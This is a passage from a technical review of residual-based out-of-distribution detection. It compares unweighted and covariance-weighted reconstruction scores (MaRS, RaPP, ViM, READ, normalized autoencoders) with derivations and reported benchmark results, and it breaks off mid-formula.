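Wang and colleagues tested ClaFR with a ResNet-50 they had trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls embeddings of the same class together. They used the four usual OOD sets and a harder one, ImageNet-O. ClaFR's average FPR95 was 41.8%, compared with 48.8% for the next best method and 49.9% for nearest neighbours. These figures aren't comparable with those of Fang and colleagues because the network and the OOD sets differ.

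The average again obscures differences between datasets. Nearest neighbours had the lower FPR95 on SUN, iNaturalist and Places, but ClaFR made up for this with a large lead on Textures (17.3% against 45.6%) and a smaller one on ImageNet-O (72.1% against 91.5%). On CIFAR-10, ClaFR had the highest average AUROC, at 96.3%, but a competitor had a lower FPR95. These are strong results for a method that uses no training data and takes 0.012 ms per input.

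To address the weakness of the plain length, Guan et al., Fang et al. and Wang et al. rescale the embedding, map it into another space or choose a different subspace, and then measure the residual with the same unweighted norm. Rescaling multiplies all the entries of an embedding by one number, so it corrects for differences between inputs but not between directions. If the residuals of familiar inputs have a hundred times more variance in one direction than in another, dividing every embedding by its length leaves that ratio about the same, and the noisier direction still dominates the norm.

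## The case for weighting the residual by its covariance

Di Salvo and colleagues address the differences between directions that remain after rescaling. They argue that autoencoders have done poorly on embeddings because of how researchers score the residuals, not because the reconstructions are bad. Even familiar inputs leave large, erratic residuals along directions of the embedding that are hard to reconstruct, while their residuals along easier directions stay near zero. When the score is the residual's plain length, this noise can hide a small deviation along an easy direction, even one that familiar inputs almost never show.

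Di Salvo and colleagues' main evidence is a comparison that changes only the score. With the same kind of autoencoder, weighting the residual by its covariance raised the average AUROC over five medical tests from 81.6% to 86.0%, which shows that the scoring matters. The comparison does not vary the quality of the reconstruction, so that may matter too, and they acknowledge that their method depends on how well the autoencoder fits the in-distribution data.

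### The MaRS algorithm and its settings

MaRS is short for Mahalanobis Residual Scoring. It follows the sequence described earlier for the chest X-ray and adds a covariance matrix:

1. Train the autoencoder on the backbone's embeddings of ID images, using squared error.
2. Compute the residual r for ID embeddings and estimate the residuals' covariance matrix Σ.
3. Score a new input by S = rᵀΣ⁻¹r.
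4. Flag the input if S exceeds the chosen percentile of held-out ID scores.

The backbone in the main experiments is a small vision transformer. The encoder and decoder have two layers each, and the hidden layers are half as wide as the embedding, so the sizes are 384, 192, 128, 192 and 384. This gives about 200,000 weights, which is very small by current standards. Training uses stochastic gradient descent for 50 epochs (passes through the data) with a learning rate of 0.001. Di Salvo and colleagues take the embeddings from before the backbone's final normalization layer because they found that normalizing makes MaRS worse, although it helps the methods they compare it with.

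MaRS needs no class labels, whereas a Mahalanobis distance on whole embeddings often uses a separate mean for each class because embeddings cluster by class. Di Salvo and colleagues reason that subtracting the reconstruction removes most of the variation between classes, so a single covariance matrix is enough for the residuals. This is plausible if the autoencoder reproduces every class about equally well. But suppose two equally common classes have residual variances of 0.01 and 0.09 along some direction, giving a pooled variance of 0.05. An input from the first class with a deviation of 0.5 then adds only 5 to the score, compared with 25 using that class's own variance.

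### What dividing by the variance does

The formula is easier to interpret in the eigenvector form of the Mahalanobis distance given earlier. If the columns of U are the eigenvectors uᵢ of Σ and the diagonal of Λ holds the eigenvalues λᵢ, then Σ = UΛUᵀ, its inverse is UΛ⁻¹Uᵀ, and

rᵀΣ⁻¹r = (Uᵀr)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ (Uᵀr) = Σᵢ (uᵢᵀr)² / λᵢ.

The same eigenvectors also split up the squared length:

‖r‖² = Σᵢ (uᵢᵀr)².

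Both scores therefore add up the same squared projections and differ only in the weights. A deviation of 0.3 in any direction adds 0.09 to the squared length. It adds 9 to the weighted score if the variance in that direction is 0.01, and about 0.02 if the variance is 4.

If the mean residual is zero, the squared projection (uᵢᵀr)² averages λᵢ on ID data. Each direction then contributes λᵢ to the average squared length but 1 to the average weighted score, which totals 384 here. On images of tumour cells, Di Salvo and colleagues found over 90% of the residual variance in fewer than a third of the directions. The other directions therefore contribute less than a tenth of the average squared length but more than two-thirds of the average weighted score.

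The Neyman–Pearson lemma, which earlier justified the plain length under equal noise, also gives the best weights under unequal noise. Suppose that familiar and unfamiliar residuals are both Gaussian with mean zero and the same eigenvectors, and that their variances along uᵢ are λᵢ and νᵢ. The log of the ratio of the two densities is then

½ Σᵢ (1/λᵢ − 1/νᵢ)(uᵢᵀr)² + constant,

so the best weight for each direction is 1/λᵢ − 1/νᵢ. What this looks like depends on where the unfamiliar inputs have their extra variance:

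| Extra variance of unfamiliar residuals along uᵢ | Best weight |
|---|---|
| Proportional to λᵢ | Proportional to 1/λᵢ, as in MaRS |
| The same amount t in every direction | t / (λᵢ(λᵢ + t)), which falls even faster than 1/λᵢ |
| aλᵢ² / (1 − aλᵢ), roughly proportional to λᵢ² | The constant a, as in the plain length |

This is a fairly strong argument for weighting. When familiar residuals have unequal variances, the plain length is the best score only if the extra variance of unfamiliar inputs falls overwhelmingly in the directions that are already noisy. Without knowing where unfamiliar inputs deviate, one might reasonably guess that they deviate equally in all directions, which would justify at least as much weighting as MaRS applies. However, the same network computes familiar and unfamiliar embeddings, so both could well vary along the same noisy directions.

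### One noisy direction and a hundred quiet ones

Suppose, for example, that ID residuals are Gaussian with mean zero and have 101 independent directions, one with variance 4 and the other 100 with variance 0.01 each. The squared length averages 4 + 100 × 0.01 = 5. The square of a zero-mean Gaussian with variance λ has variance 2λ², so the standard deviation of the squared length is √(2 × 16 + 100 × 2 × 0.0001) ≈ 5.66, nearly all of it from the direction with variance 4. The weighted score averages 101, with a standard deviation of √202 ≈ 14.2.

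One kind of unfamiliar input shifts the residual by 0.05, or half a standard deviation, in every low-variance direction. Another shifts it by 6, or three standard deviations, along the high-variance direction. Both thresholds accept 95% of ID inputs.

| | Squared length | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Average increase from the quiet shift | 0.25 (0.04 standard deviations) | 25 (1.8 standard deviations) |
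| Share of those inputs flagged | 5.2% | about 49% |
| Average increase from the noisy shift | 36 (6.4 standard deviations) | 9 (0.6 standard deviations) |
| Share of those inputs flagged | 85% | about 16% |

Neither score is better in general. The plain length barely detects the quiet shift, flagging shifted inputs at close to the 5% rate at which it flags unshifted ones. The weighted score misses most of the noisy shifts, partly because it gives that direction a low weight, but mainly because the shift is confined to one direction. Every direction adds the same amount of noise to the weighted score, so a deviation in one has to stand out against the noise of all 101. The weighted score would miss a shift of three standard deviations along a single quiet direction just as often, since that would also add just 9. The plain length does well on the noisy shift because it comes close to testing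 the noisy direction alone.

### The mean residual

The published MaRS formula scores the residual r without subtracting the mean ID residual m, even though its covariance matrix measures spread around m. Suppose ID residuals along one direction have a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.01. A typical input with a residual of 0.2 adds 0.04/0.01 = 4 to the score, while an input with a residual of 0, two standard deviations from the mean, adds nothing. Subtracting m would reverse these two contributions.

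Writing r = m + e shows what happens over all directions:

rᵀΣ⁻¹r = eᵀΣ⁻¹e + 2mᵀΣ⁻¹e + mᵀΣ⁻¹m.

The last term is the same for every input, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The middle term makes detection worse because it lowers the score of deviations that point against m and adds noise to the scores of familiar inputs. For Gaussian residuals, this noise has variance 4mᵀΣ⁻¹m, compared with 2 × 384 = 768 for the first term. A mean residual of 0.1 standard deviations in each of the 384 directions would add about 15, which hardly matters. A mean residual of 0.7 standard deviations would add about 750 and nearly double the variance.

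PCA avoids the problem because it centres the data, so its mean residual m on the training set is zero. An autoencoder whose last layer adds a bias (a learned constant for each entry) also has a mean training residual of zero if training converges, because the gradient of the loss with respect to that bias is −2m.

The MaRS settings may not train long enough to remove the offset on small datasets. The smallest training set has 1,535 skin images. With an assumed batch size of 128, 50 epochs give 600 updates, and each update reduces the offset by 0.2% through the bias, or about 70% overall. If the software averages the squared error over the 384 entries instead of summing it, as many standard loss functions do, the bias removes less than 1% of the offset overall. The other weights can also reduce the offset, so the true figure is hard to predict. Subtracting m takes almost no computation and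 would remove whatever offset remains.

### Weighted residuals before MaRS

Engineers who monitor factories were scoring residuals long before anyone applied the idea to embeddings. They fit PCA to sensor readings from normal operation and watch for readings that the leading components can't explain. The usual measure is the Q statistic, which Eigenvector's *T-Squared Q residuals and Contributions*, a guide to statistical software, defines as the sum of squared residual entries. For centred readings x and retained components in the columns of P,

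Q = xᵀ(I − PPᵀ)x.

Q is the squared, unweighted length of the residual. Jackson and Mudholkar (1979) developed tests for whether the residual of one observation, or of a group, is too large. They assumed that the covariance matrix is known, which they considered reasonable for many quality-control applications. For Gaussian data, Q has mean Σλᵢ and variance 2Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the covariance eigenvalues for the directions that PCA leaves out. The covariance therefore determines where the threshold should be, even though the score does not use it.

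The covariance can also supply weights. Dividing each squared projection by its variance gives a weighted version of Q,

Σᵢ₌ₖ₊₁ᵈ (uᵢᵀx)² / λᵢ,

where k is the number of retained components and d the number of sensors. If PCA takes the place of the autoencoder in MaRS, the MaRS score becomes this sum. Work on finding errors with principal components is older still, as the title of Hawkins's *The Detection of Errors in Multivariate Data Using Principal Components* (1974) indicates.

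In *Accurate and fast anomaly detection in industrial processes and IoT environments*, Tonini, Vandin and colleagues (2024) present a more recent industrial method that applies the Mahalanobis distance directly to the readings, without any reconstruction. They prove that when the leading components explain nearly all the variance, an observation's distance approaches the distance computed from the remaining components alone. MaRS relies on the same amplification of low-variance directions. The amplification applies to an observation with a fixed deviation in those directions, but on familiar data every direction still contributes 1 on average, however small its variance.

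Tonini and colleagues also show why a percentile is a sensible threshold. If residuals with 384 entries were exactly Gaussian with mean zero, the weighted score would follow a chi-squared distribution with 384 degrees of freedom, so the 95% threshold could be set at about 431 without held-out data. But the readings they collected from a tissue-paper machine were far from Gaussian even in normal operation, so they set thresholds from the observed distances. The percentile threshold in MaRS also doesn't assume a particular distribution.

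#### Errors of sequence models

Researchers working on sensor data combined autoencoders with covariance weighting at least ten years before MaRS. Malhotra, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2016), in *LSTM-based Encoder-Decoder for Multi-sensor Anomaly Detection*, trained an autoencoder made of LSTMs, networks that process a sequence one step at a time, to rebuild stretches of normal readings. At each time step they took the absolute error e = |x − x̂|. They then fitted a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ to the errors on normal sequences that they had not used to fit the weights, and scored new readings by

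(e − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(e − μ).

Unlike MaRS, this formula must subtract the mean, because absolute errors are never negative. As a result, a perfect reconstruction scores as slightly abnormal. If the signed errors are Gaussian, an error of zero gets the same score as an error of 1.6 standard deviations. This is harmless when the threshold is well above that score.

The experiments by Malhotra and colleagues can't show whether covariance weighting helps. Three of the five datasets have a single signal, and the 12 engine sensors in the other two were reduced to their first principal component. On every dataset, the covariance matrix is therefore a single number, and dividing all the scores by it leaves their ranking unchanged. The detector's precision was at least 83% on every dataset, but it would have done just as well without the division.

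The covariance matrix mattered more in an earlier LSTM detector, which predicts readings instead of reconstructing them. *ODE-Augmented Training Improves Anomaly Detection in Sensor Data from Machines* (2016) describes how the detector's error vector for one reading combines the errors of several predictions made at different earlier times. These errors are likely to be correlated, so a fitted Gaussian can use their covariance. The approach later became standard enough for *Deep Multi-Task Learning for Anomalous Driving Detection* (2019), a paper on car sensor data, to present Mahalanobis scoring of an LSTM autoencoder's errors as the existing method.

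#### RaPP's plain and normalized sums

*RaPP* (Kim, Shim and colleagues, 2020) directly compares weighted and unweighted scores. Its method compares an input x with its reconstruction x̂ inside the autoencoder as well as at its output. It runs x and then x̂ through the encoder and joins the differences hᵢ(x) − hᵢ(x̂) from all the layers into one vector, d, where hᵢ(x) is the output of the encoder's i-th layer and h₀(x) is x.

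The plain score, called SAP, is ‖d‖². For the normalized score, called NAP, Kim and colleagues put the difference vectors of n training examples in the rows of a matrix, subtract the mean row m, and factor the result as ASVᵀ by singular value decomposition. Then

NAP = ‖S⁻¹Vᵀ(d − m)‖² = (d − m)ᵀ VS⁻²Vᵀ (d − m).

VS²Vᵀ is n times the covariance matrix of the differences, so NAP is the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by n and gives the same ranking. In *Enhancing Predictive Maintenance with Machine Learning*, MakinaRocks, the company that developed NAP, also describes it as equivalent to the Mahalanobis distance.

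The company's patent, *Novelty Detection Using Deep Learning Neural Network* (Yoon, Shim and colleagues, 2022), gives detailed results on ten datasets, including records from milling machines, asteroid measurements, steel defects and handwritten digits. Where a dataset had several classes and no labelled anomalies, Yoon and colleagues either trained on one class and treated the rest as novel, or trained on all classes but one. The table shows AUROC averaged over the resulting 15 settings for three types of autoencoder. The variational and adversarial types also push the bottleneck values towards a chosen distribution.

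| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error of the input | SAP | NAP | Settings where NAP beats SAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.0% | 73.2% | 77.6% | 12 of 15 |
| Variational | 66.7% | 65.0% | 75.2% | 15 of 15 |
| Adversarial | 75.4% | 75.9% | 77.6% | 13 of 15 |

Using the autoencoder's internal activations helps little without normalization, and it hurts with the variational autoencoder. Normalization improves the average AUROC for all three types of autoencoder. With the ordinary autoencoder, the largest gain is on steel defects with one familiar class, from 62.9% to 84.5% AUROC. The largest loss is on one of the milling tasks, from 75.5% to 70.7%.

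A rerun on the handwritten digits had mixed results. Aiden-Jeon, in the code repository *RaPP*, reports a small advantage for NAP with the ordinary autoencoder, 91.6% against 90.8%. With the variational autoencoder, NAP reached only 87.3%, below both SAP (93.0%) and the ordinary reconstruction error (88.0%). In the patent's comparable test, with nine familiar digits and one novel one, NAP beat SAP by two points. This reversal on the same data suggests that the benefit can depend on implementation details.

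RaPP supports weighting, but it isn't a clean test of weighting for residuals on frozen embeddings. NAP subtracts a mean and SAP doesn't, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of weighting. The vector d also combines layers whose outputs can differ greatly in scale, and a plain sum lets the layers with the largest values dominate. A residual from a single layer doesn't have this problem, so weighting may have less to correct. Engineers have nonetheless kept using both scores, for example as indicators of wear in aircraft engines (*Uncertainty Quantification as a Complementary Latent Health Indicator for Remaining Useful Life*, 2025).

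### Between the two norms

A detector doesn't have to choose between no weighting and full weighting. The simplest compromise is per-coordinate scaling, which divides each squared entry of the residual by that entry's own variance:

Σⱼ rⱼ² / Σⱼⱼ,

where Σⱼⱼ is the j-th diagonal entry of the covariance matrix. This takes only 384 variances, and it corrects for entries that are noisier than others. However, it ignores correlations. In the earlier two-dimensional example, both coordinates have a variance of 5, so scaling divides everything by 5 and ranks (3, 3) above (2, −2), just as the plain length does. Only the full covariance matrix, which includes the correlation, reverses that order.

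Strong correlations are a problem for the full matrix too, because when some entries nearly determine others, some eigenvalues are close to zero and their inverses are very large. In the extreme case of a linear autoencoder, the residuals have no component in the 128 directions that it reproduces, so Σ has 128 eigenvalues of zero and no inverse. Tonini and colleagues deal with near-zero eigenvalues by dropping variables. They regress each sensor on all the others, remove the most predictable one, and repeat until the others explain at most 80% of any remaining sensor's variance.

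Dropping variables makes the inverse stable but discards some of the information that weighting is supposed to use. If two sensors always rise and fall together, the difference between them varies very little, and a break in their relationship would show up in that difference. With one sensor removed, no score can detect the break.

Shrinkage keeps all the directions and limits their weights. It mixes the covariance matrix with a multiple of the identity matrix I:

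Σ(α) = (1 − α)Σ + αvI.

Here v is the average of the eigenvalues and α is a number from 0 to 1. Adding a multiple of I doesn't change the eigenvectors, so the score becomes

Σᵢ (uᵢᵀr)² / ((1 − α)λᵢ + αv).

At α = 0 this is the MaRS score, which has no shrinkage term. At α = 1 every direction has weight 1/v, so the ranking is the same as ranking by the residual's plain length. For α between 0 and 1, no weight can exceed 1/(αv), however small the eigenvalue. This bound also limits the harm when a small sample underestimates a variance.

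The transition appears in the 101-direction example, where v is 5/101, or about 0.05. The last two columns give the average score increase, in ID standard deviations, from the two shifts described earlier.

| α | Weight of a quiet direction relative to the noisy one | Shift of 0.05 in every quiet direction | Shift of 6 along the noisy direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (MaRS) | 400 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 258 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
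| 0.5 | 68 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 9.8 | 0.4 | 6.2 |
| 1 (plain length) | 1 | 0.04 | 6.4 |

Setting α = 0.5 is a good compromise because it keeps most of full weighting's sensitivity to the quiet shift and is five times as sensitive to the noisy one. At the 95% threshold, it flags roughly 40% of inputs with the quiet shift and 70% of those with the noisy shift, whereas the unweighted and fully weighted scores each miss at least five in six inputs with one of the shifts. Real residuals have many different variances, so the best α could be quite different for them.

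Choosing α is harder than computing the score. A hospital with only adult X-rays could choose the α whose Gaussian gives the highest likelihood to held-out adult residuals. That would guard against a badly estimated covariance matrix, but the α that best fits adult X-rays may not be the best for detecting out-of-distribution images.

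## The case for adding a second signal to the residual

The plain length, the weighted score and every compromise between them depend on r alone. If the autoencoder reconstructs an unfamiliar input as well as a familiar one, none of them can detect it. MaRS relies on this not happening. Di Salvo and colleagues describe the autoencoder as mapping an OOD embedding back toward the surface where familiar embeddings lie, which leaves a residual. Others object that an OOD embedding may already lie on that surface, and they either combine the residual with a second signal or train the autoencoder so that it reconstructs fewer unfamiliar inputs well.

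### Far from the data but on the surface

For example, PCA perfectly reconstructs the point (30, 30) from the earlier table, although it lies far from the data. The same can happen with any linear autoencoder. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span its subspace, moving an embedding by Uc, for any vector c, changes r by (I − UUᵀ)Uc = Uc − Uc = 0, so the score stays the same under any norm. Suppose a child's chest X-ray has the same noise as an adult's and differs only by a shift within the 128 dimensions that the autoencoder reproduces. Both scores flag it 5% of the time, as often as they flag an adult film, whether the shift has length 1 or 100. Weighting can help if the input lies slightly off the surface, but only if its residual points in directions where familiar residuals barely vary.

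In *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove that PCA and linear autoencoders perfectly reconstruct some points at any chosen distance from the training data. They construct these points by starting at the edge of the projected training data and moving outward within the subspace.

Nonlinear autoencoders can behave the same way. Many use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Far enough outside the data, moving further out no longer switches any unit on or off, so the network acts like a linear one. Bouman and Heskes trained small ReLU autoencoders on two-dimensional data and found near-perfect reconstruction in regions well outside the training points and in the gap between two clusters. Sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large inputs, mostly prevented this far from the data but not between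 the clusters.

One autoencoder, trained on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s, reconstructed an image that resembled none of them with an error of 0.014, while its lowest error on the training digits was 8.47. However, Bouman and Heskes found this image by searching for it, picking a point in the two-dimensional bottleneck and decoding it. Regions that decode to such images didn't appear for every choice of digits or random starting weights, and some disappeared and came back during training. The result shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct anomalies well, but not that it often does so for ordinary unfamiliar inputs. For a detector on embeddings to fail this way, the backbone would also have to map a real input to an anomalous embedding that the autoencoder reconstructs well.

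### The width of the bottleneck

A wider bottleneck lets the autoencoder reproduce more directions, which leaves fewer directions in which an unfamiliar input can produce a residual. If the bottleneck is too narrow, though, ordinary variation among familiar inputs stays in the residual as noise.

Suppose embeddings have 384 independent Gaussian directions, 100 with variance 1 and 284 with variance 0.01, and we use PCA in place of the autoencoder. Unfamiliar embeddings have the same noise plus a shift of length 2 in a random direction. The last two columns show how much the shift raises each score on average, measured in standard deviations of that score on in-distribution (ID) data.

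| Bottleneck | Directions left for the residual | Squared length | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 334 | 0.3 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 284 | 12.4 | 12.4 |
| 300 | 84 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| 380 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 384 | 0 | none | none |

Weighting nearly removes the penalty for a narrow bottleneck, because it discounts the noisy directions that remain in the residual. It doesn't help with a wide bottleneck, because in this example the directions left in the residual all have the same variance, so the weighted and unweighted scores are equivalent. With a bottleneck of 384, the autoencoder copies every input and there is no residual to score.

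Nonlinear autoencoders can also learn to copy their inputs. *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* (Yoon, Noh and Park, 2021) describes an autoencoder with a three-dimensional bottleneck that learned to reproduce two-dimensional points almost exactly, wherever they lay.

Narrowing the bottleneck doesn't always fix the problem. In *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, the CMS Collaboration (2025), which runs a particle physics experiment at CERN, trained autoencoders on eight features of simulated jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. The familiar jets came from events with top quarks, and the unfamiliar ones contained hypothetical dark matter particles. With a bottleneck of six numbers, the AUROC was close to 50%, and reducing it to as few as two gave similar results. The AUROC had been higher early in training, but it fell as the autoencoder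 got better at reconstructing familiar jets, because it was learning to reconstruct the unfamiliar ones too.

### Distance within the bottleneck

An early remedy was to check where an input lands inside the bottleneck. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, trained autoencoders on the pixels of a single handwritten digit and treated the other nine digits as unfamiliar. If h is the code, meaning the numbers in the bottleneck for an image x, their hybrid score is

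s(x) = D(x)/σ_D + ℓ(x)/σ_ℓ, where D(x) = √((h − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − m)).

Here m and C are the mean and covariance matrix of the training codes, and ℓ is the reconstruction error. The scaling factors σ_D and σ_ℓ are the standard deviations of the two parts on held-out familiar images, so neither part dominates just because its values are larger.

C is the covariance of the codes, not of the residuals. The hybrid score uses C to evaluate the part of an embedding that the autoencoder keeps and leaves the reconstruction error unweighted, whereas MaRS weights the part that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. The hybrid score's results are therefore not evidence for weighting residuals.

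Denouden and colleagues tried ten bottleneck sizes, from 2 to 798. For each digit, their main comparison uses the size at which reconstruction error alone worked best. At those sizes, the hybrid had a lower FPR95 for eight of the ten digits. The table includes the largest failure, for the digit 5, and two wider bottlenecks for that digit.

| Familiar digit | Bottleneck | FPR95, reconstruction error | FPR95, hybrid |
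|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 8 | 72.3% | 41.3% |
| 8 | 8 | 99.8% | 62.5% |
| 5 | 2 | 27.2% | 65.6% |
| 5 | 32 | 99.8% | 20.2% |
| 5 | 798 | 99.7% | 93.3% |

The failure on the digit 5 depends on the bottleneck size. When the bottleneck has only two numbers, the codes of different digits probably overlap, so the distance adds mostly noise. With 32 numbers, the reconstruction error is almost useless by itself, yet the hybrid does better than either score did with two. The hybrid thus makes a wider bottleneck usable, but it declines at the largest sizes, possibly because of the architecture. The layer before the bottleneck seems to output only 98 numbers, so a code longer than that would have a singular or nearly singular covariance matrix.

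These percentages probably don't follow the usual definition of FPR95, because Denouden and colleagues' published precision figures make sense only if unfamiliar digits count as positives. Each percentage would then be the share of familiar digits wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. On that reading, the 99.8% for the digit 8 means that at least one in twenty of the other digits has a lower error than almost every 8. These are probably mostly 1s, which are simple to reconstruct and make up more than a tenth of the other digits.

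The hybrid assumes that familiar codes form a single cluster. When there are several classes, a code between clusters can be close to the overall mean and get a low distance. Bouman and Heskes found a well-reconstructed anomaly whose code lay between those of 0s and 1s, and they warn that distances in the bottleneck don't always help. Denouden and colleagues left the case of several familiar classes to future work.

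### ViM's extra class

A classifier can supply a second signal without any measurement inside the bottleneck. Guan and colleagues multiplied a residual ratio by the energy score, while Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, turn the residual into the score of an additional class. This is a different team from the one that developed ClaFR. Their method, short for virtual-logit matching, has five steps:

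1. Move the origin of the embedding space to a point chosen so that the constants in the classifier's last layer drop out.
2. Find the main subspace of the training embeddings with an eigendecomposition, as in PCA but around the new origin. Wang and colleagues keep 1,000 dimensions for embeddings with more than 1,500 entries, and 512 otherwise.
3. Compute the length of a new embedding's residual, ‖r‖.
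4. Multiply it by a constant α, the average highest logit on training images divided by their average residual length. The result, α‖r‖, is the virtual logit.
5. Add the virtual logit to the classifier's own logits f₁, …, f_C and convert them all to probabilities. The probability of the extra class is the score.

In symbols,

s = exp(α‖r‖) / (exp(α‖r‖) + Σ_c exp(f_c)).

An increasing function of s gives the same ranking, and the function −log(1/s − 1) turns it into

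α‖r‖ − log Σ_c exp(f_c).

ViM therefore subtracts the logarithm in the energy score from the scaled residual. An input looks unfamiliar if it has a long residual, fits no class well, or both.

Wang and colleagues tested this on BiT, a ResNet variant trained on ImageNet. OpenImage-O is a set of 17,632 photographs that they had people check one by one. The table gives the AUROC of ViM and its two components.

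| OOD set | Energy | Residual length | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImage-O | 84.8% | 80.6% | 91.5% |
| Textures | 81.1% | 97.7% | 98.9% |
| iNaturalist | 84.5% | 76.8% | 89.3% |
| ImageNet-O | 63.6% | 81.6% | 83.9% |
| Average | 78.5% | 84.1% | 90.9% |

The combination beats both components on every set, which is good evidence that they carry different information. The gain is smaller on a vision transformer, where the average AUROC was 94.9% for the energy score, 92.9% for the residual and 96.2% for ViM. Choosing α requires no OOD data, and changing it by a constant factor did not improve results overall.

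However, ViM doesn't solve the geometric problem. Because α scales the virtual logit to match the highest ordinary logit, a typical training image has a combined score near zero or slightly below. An image exactly on the surface has a virtual logit of zero. Even if its ordinary logits for 1,000 classes were also all zero, giving no evidence for any class, its combined score would be −log 1,000 ≈ −6.9, so it would look more familiar than a typical training image. The ordinary logits may not reflect distance either, since moving an embedding outward along a class's weight vector raises that class's logit. ViM mainly helps with inputs that have ordinary residuals and low logits.

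The results on iNaturalist fit this limitation. Its images have the smallest average residual of the four sets, and two of the classifier-based methods that Wang and colleagues tested outperformed ViM on it. Another limitation is that ViM needs the classifier's last layer as well as training embeddings. A backbone trained without labels has no logits to combine with the residual unless someone trains a classifier on top of it.

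### Carrying pixel errors into the classifier

The autoencoder can also work on pixels while the scoring happens in the classifier's embedding space. *READ* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs an image x as x̂, runs both images through the classifier's feature extractor g, and compares the embeddings g(x) and g(x̂). This comparison is meant to measure how much the reconstruction changes the image's content rather than its individual pixels.

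One version, READ-MD, uses an existing classifier. Its two signals are

A = minᵢ (g(x) − μᵢ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (g(x) − μᵢ) and

B = (g(x) − g(x̂))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (g(x) − g(x̂)),

where μᵢ is the mean embedding of class i and Σ is the covariance of the embeddings around their class means. A is the distance to the nearest class, and B is the reconstruction error. Although B is a weighted length, its weights come from how embeddings vary within a class, not from how reconstruction errors vary on familiar data, so it differs from the MaRS score. The other version, READ-ED, retrains the classifier with a learned centre for each class and uses plain squared distances.

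Jiang and colleagues found that reconstruction error depends heavily on how complex an image is. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, simple unfamiliar images such as house numbers tended to have smaller errors than familiar ones. Unfamiliar images about as complex as the familiar ones had similar errors, and only more complex images had clearly larger ones. To address this, they add the image's compressed size as a second signal. If the size falls within the middle 90% of sizes for the training images, they halve B. Otherwise they leave B unchanged. This makes unusually simple or complex images stand out more, but it can't separate unfamiliar images of ordinary complexity from familiar ones.

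The gains come from several sources. Averaged over nine OOD sets, READ-MD had these results with CIFAR-10:

| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest class, A | 46.3% | 90.2% |
| Reconstruction error, B | 55.3% | 75.4% |
| A + B | 37.6% | 90.8% |
| With the complexity adjustment | 33.3% | 92.3% |
| Also with small changes to the input | 28.5% | 93.4% |

The reconstruction error helps at the working threshold but hardly changes the AUROC. It helps READ-ED much less, lowering the FPR95 only from 13.7% to 12.4%. READ-MD also does badly when the OOD images resemble CIFAR-10. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, its FPR95 was 76.5%, compared with 50.5% for the energy score. Both versions need a labelled training set, a classifier and a separate image autoencoder, which Jiang and colleagues trained for 2,000 epochs. A hospital that chose to reconstruct embeddings to save computation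 would lose much of that saving.

### Making the error rise outside the data

Ordinary training lowers the error on familiar inputs and places no direct constraint on the error anywhere else. Yoon, Noh and Park add such a constraint by treating the autoencoder as a probability model. Their normalized autoencoder assigns an input z the density

p(z) = exp(−ℓ(z)/T) / Ω,

where ℓ is the reconstruction error, T is a constant, and Ω is whatever number makes the density integrate to one over all possible inputs. Because the total is fixed, a low error in an empty region uses up probability that the model could have given to the training data. Maximizing the likelihood of the data therefore does two things at each update. It lowers the error on training examples and raises it on samples drawn from the model itself. These samples come from a random search that drifts towards low error, so they tend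 to find the regions that the autoencoder reconstructs too well.

The effect is exact in the linear case. Yoon and colleagues show that a linear normalized autoencoder is a Gaussian model, and that under certain conditions its best covariance matrix is that of the data. In the earlier example, with variances of 9 and 1 along the two diagonals and T = 2, the trained autoencoder reproduces only two-thirds of a point's component along the rising diagonal and nothing along the falling one. The squared errors of (3, 3), (2, −2) and (30, 30) then equal their squared Mahalanobis distances in the earlier table. With this kind of training, the plain length of the residual accounts for both the unequal variances and the distance along the surface.

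The improvement was large on image pixels. A plain autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 17.5% on house numbers, so it usually reconstructed them better than the images it had trained on. The normalized autoencoder reached 92.0%. When nine handwritten digits were familiar and the tenth was unfamiliar, the average AUROC rose from 67.7% to 95.5%. The method also works in principle on learned embeddings, and *Semi-visible jets, energy-based models, and self-supervision* (2023) applies it to embeddings of particle jets.

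Training is the difficult part. The CMS Collaboration found that the two opposing terms in the loss could grow without limit. A modified loss prevented this, but after about 4,000 epochs the autoencoder began to reconstruct unfamiliar jets again, and this didn't show in the loss. The collaboration's Wasserstein normalized autoencoder instead minimizes the Wasserstein distance between the training data and the model's samples, which is the smallest average distance that the points of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. Training was stable, and detection was best when this distance was smallest, so researchers can use it to decide when to stop training without any unfamiliar examples. The method worked equally well when every hidden layer was wider than the input, so it doesn't rely on a bottleneck to prevent copying.

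Moving from eight features to an embedding would be hard. The error in estimating the Wasserstein distance from n samples shrinks no faster than about n^(−1/d) in d dimensions. Halving it takes about 2⁸ = 256 times as many samples with eight features, and 2³⁸⁴ times as many with 384. The CMS Collaboration suggests averaging the distance over one-dimensional projections, which avoids this dependence on d. Training can also take up to ten times as long as for an ordinary normalized autoencoder, although scoring a new input takes no longer.

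### A second subspace for outliers

RecOE, from Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compares two reconstruction errors. One subspace fits the familiar embeddings and the other fits auxiliary outliers, which are unfamiliar images collected for training. After scaling an embedding to unit length, the method centres it separately for each subspace and computes the squared residuals E_in and E_out. The score is

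s = E_in − E_out,

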